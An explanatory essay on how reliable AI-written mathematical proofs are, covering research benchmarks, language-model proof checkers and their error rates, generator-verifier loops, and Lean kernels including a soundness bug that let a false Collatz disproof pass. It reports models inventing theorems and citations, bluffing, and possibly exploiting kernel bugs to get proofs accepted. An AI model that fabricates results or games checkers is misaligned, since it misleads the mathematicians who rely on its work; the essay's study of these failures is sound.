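Testing moved on to research problems, which have no marking scheme. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own work in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could attempt the questions. They didn't grade the attempts. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. The June batch added that review, and Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training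 data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Models look better on tests that check only the final answer. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research questions with known answers. When five models each tried every question once, 41 went unsolved. Twenty attempts by each of three models reduced that to 16, and a few more by two slower models reduced it to two. At about the same time, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote acceptable proofs for five of the ten First Proof problems. The questions were different, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difficulty of proof. Repeated attempts also helped in Leipzig because the organisers knew the answers and could recognise a single correct attempt among twenty, which a mathematician working on an open question can't do.

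Problems have become harder as models have changed, so comparing systems on the same problems is a fairer way to judge whether newer models make fewer errors and whether those errors are harder to find. In June the weakest of the four, Princeton's Momus, passed on one problem out of ten, and many of its failures were easy to spot. It tried to prove the opposite of the truth on two problems, and on another it invented a definition and cited a paper older than the concept. (Technical faults had corrupted part of its run.) ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five, and its failures included the slip about "almost everywhere" and a lemma whose slightly weaker form is an unsolved conjecture. It also invented Guth's theorem, an error Guth himself would soon have spotted. Stronger systems do seem to leave errors that take more expertise to find, but they still make crude ones.

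Language models now point out gaps in their answers somewhat more often. Of the 22 answers in June that needed major revisions or were beyond repair, at least five stated that they were incomplete, although one of the five then continued as if the solution were complete. The other 17 or so gave no such warning, so the referees had to find the problem.

A system's error rate also depends heavily on what people ask of it. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and required proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved seven of First Proof's ten problems, solved two of these (3 per cent). If it had written ordinary prose instead, and had offered a wrong proof for just one in ten of the problems it could not solve, a reader would have received about seven wrong proofs along with the two right ones. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, and BrokenMath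 suggests that the real rate may be higher. A proof of a famous open problem therefore deserves much more suspicion than the same system's proof of a routine lemma.

### What readers notice

Specialists who expect errors find many of them, and the First Proof referees did not seem to be misled by style. The quality of these systems' writing was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. The referees rejected the clearly written answer about matroids and passed answers that they disliked reading. All three referees of a proof about lattices judged it correct and complete, although one said that its conceptual underpinnings had been "stripped out" and another called it "not well written". In October, a third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the top system, received negative average scores for exposition.

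These referees had advantages that most readers lack. They worked in the field of the problem, somebody had already solved it, and their task was to look for faults. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that in her experience in 2025, chatbots tended to be right about standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier. Every model she asked assumed that a theory which holds for ordinary categories, a kind of algebraic structure, carries over unchanged to certain infinite-dimensional ones. Experts in her field know that it does not, but a student would have had no reason to doubt the answer, and a second chatbot would have made the same mistake.

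Even specialists needed time to check some answers. One answer about matroids relied on a "fact" with two citations, one covering only a special case and the other irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They spent a long time looking for a way to prove it, then debated whether to reject the paper or ask for major revisions. A referee of another answer estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it properly. Experts can also disagree. *RMA* (2026), which presents a system for research mathematics, recorded a split verdict as "inconclusive" when mathematicians judged proofs of the February problems.

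None of these evaluations measured how many errors the readers missed. In June, 30 referees read 39 answers of up to 12 pages at a two-day meeting, writing two or three reports on each answer. Each referee had about three or four answers to read, with roughly half a day for each. Some of the 17 answers that passed may contain errors that nobody found. Errors in model-written work do surface later. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that within four days of OpenAI's October release, 14 proofs had needed repairs, in addition to the three withdrawn. They consider this normal for frontier mathematics.

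Researchers could measure how often readers miss errors by planting known errors in model-written proofs and counting how many go unnoticed. They could vary the style of the writing separately from the errors, and include students as well as specialists among the readers. Graded tests like First Proof can't be used to measure this, because their only standard of correctness is the referees' verdict. They do show that checking answers now takes much more effort than producing them. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October cost $36 to produce, and grading the five systems took thirty experts two days.

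## Can a language model check a proof?

Expert readers are scarce and slow, so developers and mathematicians increasingly ask another language model to check a proof. A check sometimes costs a fraction of a cent, but the model can accept a proof that contains a real error (a false acceptance) or reject a sound one (a false rejection). A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake a model tends to make. For example, if two thirds of the proofs in a test are wrong, a program that rejects every proof is right two thirds of the time.

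### Ways of asking

The simplest way to check a proof with a language model is to give it the problem and the proof and ask whether the proof is correct. The model answers yes or no, perhaps with a reason, but the user learns little about which steps it examined.

Asking for the first wrong step, or for every wrong step, is more useful because each objection then points to a place in the text. Long proofs are harder to check this way, since models tend to do worse as their input grows. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, therefore have a model rewrite the proof as short blocks in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model checks each block separately, taking the blocks it depends on as proved, and a final pass separates serious objections from trivial ones. In one olympiad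 solution, an early block showed that a certain set never contains both *d* and −*d*. A later block used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but {1, −2} is a counterexample. The checker was given both blocks and caught the error.

A model can also grade a proof against a reference solution. This suits contests and courses, but it can't be done for an open problem, which has no reference solution.

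Any of these requests can be sent to several models, or to one model several times. Under majority rule, a proof passes if most of the votes favour it. Under unanimity, a proof is rejected if even one vote goes against it, so there are fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

Results from 2025 looked encouraging. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges with olympiad experience label 5,062 model-written proofs, mostly of school-level competition problems. On a sample of 292 proofs, a single GPT-5 verdict matched the human label 89.3 per cent of the time, and the majority of five verdicts did so 90.8 per cent of the time. When two people judged the same proof, they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time.

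*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad answers with expert marks. It also reported a correlation of 0.87 between the scores of an automatic grader and those of human experts across 170 AI systems. That is good enough for ranking systems, but it isn't enough to judge whether a particular proof is correct, and the paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking.

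Three studies from 2026 make it possible to separate the two kinds of error. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, ran three cheap models on all of IMO-GradingBench, with reference solutions. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, had GPT-5.6 Luna review each answer to a textbook exercise against a reference eight times, and accepted the answer only if no review found a substantive error. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, compared seven models with 48 experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. The models had a marking rubric for each problem.

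| Proofs | Checker | Wrong proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad (Grayzel) | Three cheap models, majority | 16% | 9% |
| Olympiad (Grayzel) | The same three, unanimous | 7% | 22% |
| Textbook exercises (Fang and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna, eight reviews, unanimous | 8.7% | 18.1% |
| University (Gonzalez and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | under 12.3% |
| University (Gonzalez and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
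| University (Gonzalez and colleagues) | Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | under 12.3% |

GPT-5.2 Pro accepted more than a third of the wrong university proofs, and about one in six of the proofs it passed was wrong, even though its overall pass rate of 74.1 per cent was close to the experts' 67.7 per cent. Models were often too lenient in combinatorics. In complex analysis several were too strict, apparently because they required every step to be written out, while experts allow standard steps to be omitted. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric barely changed its agreement with the experts.

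It isn't clear why the university figures are so much worse. Grayzel suspects that having a reference solution makes checking much easier, and cites a study in which cheap models without one trailed the best models by about 10 per cent. But when Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges the official solutions, accuracy hardly changed. The university study also used older models and more advanced mathematics.

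Tests on research-level proofs are small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs, ten of them flawed. GPT-5.4, asked directly, accepted some flawed proofs and rejected some valid ones for pedantic reasons. A stricter step-by-step checker caught all ten flawed proofs but passed only eight of the eleven valid ones. With only ten flawed proofs in the test, a checker that misses one in four on average could still catch them all by luck.

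A model cannot always agree with experts, because experts disagree with one another. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level problems, pairs of human graders gave the same progress score, from 0 to 3, in only 56.2 per cent of cases. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, agreement measured by kappa was 0.48 to 0.64 between a model and experts, and 0.48 to 0.77 between experts. The model seemed to have particular trouble with subtle errors about definitions in long proofs.

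### Why a second opinion may repeat the first

A model's answer varies from one run to the next, so a second reading may catch a slip that the first one missed. A second reading is much less likely to correct a mistake that the model has learned. If a model has learned that a theorem holds more generally than it does, it will probably accept a misuse of the theorem every time. A different model may well have learned the same mistake, because developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways. Riehl's chatbots, which all carried a theory over to a setting where it fails, seem to be an example.

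Most of the statistical evidence comes from outside mathematics. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so a more accurate model may not give a better second opinion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Using a different type of program may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of an automated judge of another kind.

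Tests on proofs support the same conclusion. Barkallah and colleagues took 16 answers from First Proof's June test, in which referees had found 24 errors. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 found 54 per cent of these errors in one run, and further runs added almost none. When the proofs were divided into blocks, it found 66 per cent in one run and 71 per cent with repeated runs. On olympiad proofs, however, eight runs of a smaller model found about 90 per cent of the wrong steps. Repetition seems to help with errors that a model can detect but sometimes misses.

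If each of the eight reviews by GPT-5.6 Luna had missed half of the wrong proofs, independently of the others, only 0.4 per cent of the wrong proofs would have passed all eight. In fact, 8.7 per cent did. People found substantive errors in 7.5 per cent of the proofs that all eight reviews had cleared.

A model may be an especially poor judge of its own work. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested were least accurate when judging proofs they had written themselves. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 76.9 per cent of its own proofs, against 85 to 88 per cent of those by the other three. Gonzalez and colleagues found that models showed almost no favouritism when marking proofs from their own family, but a model can mark impartially and still miss errors it would have made itself. Using a different developer's model as the checker makes sense, though the gain may be modest.

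### Systems that write, criticise and revise

Many systems now check their proofs before a person reads them. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, described in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), has three parts, all built on Gemini. A Generator writes a candidate solution, a Verifier checks it for flaws, and a Reviser handles solutions that need minor fixes. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the cycle repeats until the Verifier approves a solution, which becomes the output. If the system reaches a preset number of attempts without an approved solution, it reports failure.

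Feng and colleagues observed that a model can often find flaws in a proof it has just written, provided that it checks the proof in a separate step, without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest this may be because training rewards a model for guessing or bluffing when it has to produce an answer, or because a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

The loop improves reliability. On a set of 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions and scored 96 per cent on them. It answered fewer than 60 per cent of the PhD-level exercises it was given, and just over 82 per cent of those answers were correct. Declining to answer saves readers a good deal of work, but the Verifier still let some wrong answers through.

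*QED* (2026) presents an open-source system of this type and reports a better result. Its prover must mark the key original step of each proof, so that it can't skip the hard part, and the verifier doesn't see the prover's reasoning. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. This is promising, but 17 correct acceptances are compatible with an error rate of up to about 16 per cent among accepted proofs.

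A loop also gives wrong proofs many chances to pass. Suppose a verifier accepts 5 per cent of wrong proofs, independently each time. If the generator can't solve the problem and submits 20 wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A real system may do worse, because revising a proof until the objections stop can remove the signs of an error without fixing it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) is named after one such failure, in which the grader keeps missing the same basic mistake in a family of attempts. Its remedy is to extract the doubtful lemma and check it in a fresh conversation, without the surrounding proof.

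In its largest trial, Aletheia left people many claimed solutions to sort through. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It returned claimed solutions to 212 of them, and mathematicians could judge 200 of those, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. The project settled 13 problems, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* cautions that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because it combines new solutions with existing ones. The academic systems in First Proof's June test tried to check their own citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues still found many citation failures.

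### Reported errors and clean reports

A reader can check a reported error without trusting the model. If the objection is that "no *d* together with −*d*" does not imply "all of one sign", the reader can try {1, −2} and confirm it in a minute. About three quarters of GPT-5.5's objections to the First Proof answers matched an error that the referees had found, so a reader who follows up four objections can expect to waste time on about one. Some objections take longer to settle, particularly those about a cited theorem, but the reader still knows which step to check.

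When a language model reports only that it found no errors in a proof, the reader has nothing specific to check and can't tell whether the model followed every step or missed an important gap. The report is still some evidence that the proof is correct, and stronger evidence if the model usually catches errors of the relevant kind, but it is a much weaker reason to accept the proof than approval by a proof assistant's kernel.

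The judges for the Open Proof Corpus used models in a way that fits this asymmetry. After the first few hundred proofs, they received a model's list of possible problems with each proof, but no verdict. They reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. They agreed with the model's verdicts no more often than before, so the lists do not seem to have biased them.

### Models as reviewers of human papers

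The same tools can look for errors in papers that people wrote. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers, posted online between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later disclosed an error in a lemma, proposition or theorem. They gave the original versions to GPT-5.4 mini. Even after eight runs, it missed roughly 40 per cent of the 109 known errors, whether it read the paper whole or in blocks. Finding the rest would still be a real help to a referee with ten hours to spend.

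It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some may have been genuine, since the authors had disclosed only the mistakes they knew about. But somebody has to check each objection, and models are poor at identifying which ones deserve attention. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models that also introduces a test of error-finding in research papers, notes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, either of which can involve only a couple of symbols.

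Even a correct objection may not threaten the theorem. One author in the collection repaired a lemma and found the main results unchanged, while another reported that nobody knew whether the main result was true. Models also seem to judge human work severely. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model often spotted real mistakes in students' proofs but penalised them more heavily than the teaching assistants did, and it sometimes gave lower marks to solutions that differed from the instructor's. An unusual method is not a fault in a research paper, but it could draw objections based more on its departure from the expected approach than on any error.

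Model-assisted review can be fast. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page human-written draft on the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and within about eight hours several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various models, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

A fluent but doubtful critique can take much longer to assess than to write. In August 2026 OpenAI published a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about groups and the algebras built from them. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, a critique appeared within a day, with the claim that the groups in the construction lacked a property that the conjecture requires. It appeared to be machine-generated, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. A mathematician at OpenAI published a rebuttal, and other readers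 pointed to an apparent error in the critique's group theory. Four weeks later the dispute was still open, though some participants had made up their minds by asking language models which side was right.

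## How does a proof assistant check a proof, and can it be fooled?

A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of a formal proof by fixed rules, so nobody has to argue about whether the steps follow. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how well it reads. But a kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture.

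### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Expressions in Lean are called terms, and every term has a type, which is the kind of thing the term is. The number 3 has the type `Nat`, and a function that doubles natural numbers has the type `Nat → Nat`. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. For example, the type 2 + 2 = 4 has such a term, but the type 2 + 2 = 5 has none.

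The form of the statement determines what kind of term can prove it.

| Statement | A term that proves it |
|---|---|
| A and B | A pair: a proof of A and a proof of B |
| If A, then B | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| Every number has property P | A function that takes any number and returns a proof that it has P |
| Some number has property P | A pair: a particular number and a proof that it has P |
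| A is false | A function that would turn any proof of A into a contradiction |

The proof about even numbers ended with a number and a proof about it, namely *m* + *n* and the reason why its double is *a* + *b*. A simpler example is the theorem that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and `fun` introduces a function. This function takes a pair, made up of a proof `a` of A and a proof `b` of B, and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel works out the type of the term starting with its innermost parts. Since `b` proves B and `a` proves A, the pair `⟨b, a⟩` proves B ∧ A. The function therefore turns proofs of A ∧ B into proofs of B ∧ A, which is what the theorem asserts, so the kernel accepts it. If the function had returned `⟨a, b⟩` instead, the pair would have had the type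 A ∧ B, and the kernel would have rejected the proof because the types didn't match. The kernel would check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the same way, but the terms would be much larger.

People seldom write long terms by hand. They use commands called tactics, such as `rw` in the even-numbers proof, to build a term piece by piece. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves the swapping theorem with a series of tactics, as a bare term, and with one tactic, `grind`, that searches for a proof automatically. In all three cases, the kernel receives a term and checks it without regard to how the author produced it, so a tactic can contain bugs without letting a false theorem through. The same applies to a language model that writes Lean.

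The kernel also calculates. The first example in LambdaClass's *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* is 1 + 1 = 2, whose whole proof is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity". The kernel checks it by evaluating both sides and confirming that they are identical. A short term can therefore take a lot of computation to check. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* contrasts the tactic `decide`, which produces a tiny term and leaves the calculation to the kernel, with `simp`, which writes out a long chain of rewriting steps.

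### Axioms and the placeholder "sorry"

Lean has three standard axioms in addition to the rules for building terms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as a single object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any nonempty type, even if nobody has a rule for finding one. Together they imply that every statement is either true or false, which mathematicians assume when they argue by contradiction.

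Authors can add axioms of their own. Someone could declare an open conjecture to be an axiom and derive consequences from it, which is legitimate as long as readers know. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof of any statement, true or false:

```
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
#print axioms wrong
```

Lean accepts this theorem with a warning. The placeholder lets an author set out the main steps of a long proof first and fill in the details later. The command on the second line lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by any other theorem it cites. Here the list contains `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder. In a finished proof, a mathematician expects at most the three standard axioms.

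The list of axioms depends on the proof, so it can change even if the theorem does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on an AI-written website, gives a one-line theorem about remainders whose proof uses two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in Lean 4.36.0. The newer release produces a different proof of a library fact, and that proof uses `Classical.choice`. The change matters only to somebody who wants to avoid that axiom, as the website had promised to do.

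### Storing a proof or discarding it

Lean keeps the whole proof term, so another program can check it later. Robin Milner and his collaborators designed LCF, a proof assistant from the early 1970s, differently. In LCF, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the functions in the kernel can create a theorem. One function might take the theorems "if A, then B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". Each function carries out one rule of logic, so a theorem can only come from valid steps, and the system can discard each step once it is done. The proof assistants Isabelle and HOL Light follow this design.

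Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, that storing proofs uses memory unnecessarily. He also objects to other features in the kernels of systems that store proofs. Lean and Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, have built-in rules for defining new kinds of object, whereas Isabelle and HOL Light construct such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic principles. This is tedious for the developers, but a mistake in the construction cannot make the system accept a false theorem. Paulson attributes several past soundness bugs in Rocq to recursive functions and pattern matching in its kernel. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though by his account only a few.

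Paulson's case for small kernels is strong, because code outside the kernel cannot cause a soundness bug. His case against storing proofs is weaker. In an LCF-style system, a user who doubts the kernel has to rerun the whole development in a repaired version, unless they recorded the steps the first time. With a stored proof, the user can check the same proof term with a different program.

### Lean's logic and set theory

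Even a perfect kernel would be useless if its rules led to a contradiction, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. In 1901, Bertrand Russell found one in the set theory of the time by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself exactly if it is not. As Hales recounts, mathematicians found two ways to avoid the contradiction. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms that restrict which sets exist, and these developed into ZFC, the set theory most mathematicians use as their foundation. Russell's own solution was type theory, in which the expression that causes the contradiction breaks the rules of grammar. Lean uses a modern type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions.

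In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ZFC into a version of Lean's type theory, and how to translate that type theory into ZFC with some extra axioms. These axioms state that there are "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. Werner's work and later work by Mario Carneiro established that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many such cardinals is consistent.

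Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved a more precise result about statements in second-order arithmetic. These are statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a statement is provable in Lean's type theory if and only if it is provable in ZFC with the extra cardinals. A mathematician who accepts those cardinals therefore has no special reason to distrust Lean's logic on these statements. A Lean proof could in principle use more than ZFC, but most working mathematicians would not consider this a serious worry. A program can still implement its logic incorrectly, which is what caused the trouble in 2026.

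### What a formal proof costs

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was the amount of work it took. In 2008 Hales gave the standard estimate as one week of work per page of textbook mathematics, or about 20 work-years for a thousand pages. His own project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture took about that long. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, with a five-year grant of £1 million. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

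In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalised the whole theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents (copies of the model working on separate parts of the task) produced about six billion tokens of output, including reasoning and failed attempts, and the finished proof has 13 million lines of Lean. About 2.5 million of those lines are automatically generated boilerplate. Anthropic has not published the cost, and Buzzard wonders whether it exceeded his grant.

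Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally told the AI agents what to work on first. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that kept a map of which theorems depended on which. An agent could pick an unproved theorem and prove it while relying on the others, even those not yet proved.

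The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one approved a lemma that was false as written, and another found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time, but the final theorem would have been safe because the kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of the lemma. Language models can therefore do reliable work with a proof assistant even if they often make mistakes.

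Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved at 10 p.m. on 17 August, but the proof still needed checking as a whole. The platform checked each theorem separately, using `sorry` in place of the proofs of any others it relied on. Two theorems that relied on each other could therefore both have passed without either being proved. To rule this out, the team had to recompile everything outside the platform, confirm that no dependencies were circular, and check the axioms. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and only the three standard axioms, with no `sorry`.

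The agents also built on earlier human work. The theorem follows from the cases where the exponent is 4 or an odd prime. In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that the new argument covers only primes from 17 upwards. A Lean proof by Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez covers the smaller odd primes, since it applies to all "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure of the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and most number theorists had no doubts, so he doesn't think the result should change anybody's mind. The result excites him because it suggests that mathematicians could soon formalise new research as they write it, and find out whether parts of the literature are as incomplete as he fears.

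Smaller projects no longer require a company's resources. Using three personal subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. They were experts in the tools, so a newcomer would probably take longer.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

A paper that comes with Lean code may look as if the checking is already done. Writing on the Xena blog in November 2026, Buzzard set out four questions to ask first, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

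1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Nobody had yet systematically checked the Lean code in OpenAI's October release against all four questions, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. The first question is about fidelity, which the kernel cannot check. The other three can be answered mainly with software, which somebody has to run.

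Compiling the code means running Lean on it from start to finish. When Anthropic sent Buzzard the Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the proof there took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer, because Lean code can do anything a program can, including deleting files.

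A claim that Lean has checked a proof should always name the version of Lean, because code that compiles today may not compile next year. Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Two no longer compiled in the current version of Lean, and only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named the version to use. The mathematics was fine, and small repairs fixed both files without changing any statement.

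The third question is whether the code proves the theorem it appears to prove, without `sorry` or extra axioms. For code by an honest author, compiling it and running `#print axioms` is normally enough. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks if a proof might be "malicious", meaning constructed to mislead users or exploit bugs. It treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. Lean code can change how Lean behaves, so a malicious file might also interfere with the commands people use to inspect it.

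For such proofs the manual recommends a tool called comparator. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a trusted file with the intended statement and a list of permitted axioms, normally the standard three. Comparator runs the submitted code in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement using only those axioms. It can also pass the proof to a second kernel. Anthropic used comparator to check that its Fermat proof proves the statement already in Mathlib, and Buzzard reran the check himself.

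The fourth question would have seemed far-fetched to most Lean users before the summer of 2026.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 becomes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. People have worked on the conjecture for nearly a century without finding a proof or a counterexample.

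On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept a proof of any statement, so the problem had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture.

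*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong. The official kernel skipped a check that Lean's logic requires. This was a programming mistake, and the logic was sound. Nanoda did make that check, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated fault that its developers had already fixed. A current copy would have rejected the proof.

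Lean's developers proposed a fix for the official kernel one hour after Gopinathan's report, and released corrected versions of Lean after reviewing the fix. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them look for more bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found further programming mistakes in the kernel. The developers fixed all of these, and nanoda had caught every one. They also changed comparator's public website to run the latest version of nanoda by default.

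An honest author was very unlikely to hit these faults by accident, because ordinary proof writing in Lean does not lead to them, so they are much less worrying for the proofs people had already written. But anyone who wanted Lean to accept a false theorem could have used them, and so could an AI system pushed to produce a proof.

It remains unclear why the two faults were found so close together. Kumar believes it was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's fault. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had become good enough to find such bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he recalls a short spike that summer in bug reports for Lean's kernel, its other checkers and other proof assistants.

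### Kernels with proofs of their own

Fixing bugs one at a time never shows that none are left. A better solution is to prove that a kernel cannot accept a proof of `False`. Carneiro had been working on such a proof for years with a kernel called lean4lean but had not finished. In late July, Breitner began trying other approaches with Claude. The first was a checker designed to justify each of its own steps in set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

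His next attempt was con-leche, the first Lean kernel with a completed consistency proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted as facts about sets. `False` is not true under any interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

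The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could undermine the result, but only if it let through a mistake in this particular proof.

A compiler also has to translate con-leche into machine instructions before a computer can run it, and Lean's compiler could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels depend on different compilers, which are very unlikely to contain the same bug.

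Since October, Lean has included a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a whole project with several kernels. It runs the official kernel, a version of that kernel with extra protection against memory errors, and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. All six accepted Artificial Wasteland's 26 files, including those that had needed repair. Mathematicians also used con-leche when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November.

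Acceptance by six checkers is weaker evidence than six independent checks would be, because some of the checkers are based on others. The hardened kernel is a variant of the official one, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. One part of lean4lean follows the official kernel so closely that both had the same bug in July. The results from the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche matter most, because each has a different design. Con-ron mainly adds protection against compiler faults.

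### Who checks the checker?

In 1979, long before Lean, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse, which no program could replace. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in November 2026 with *The Industrialization of Noise*, which argues that formal proof only moves the need for trust to a place where it is harder to see. Anyone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath, all of which people wrote and any of which may have bugs.

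In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a flaw to the programs it translates. Reading a program's source code would not reveal the flaw, because it exists only in the translated version. In principle this can happen at any level, so no amount of checking can remove the need to trust something.

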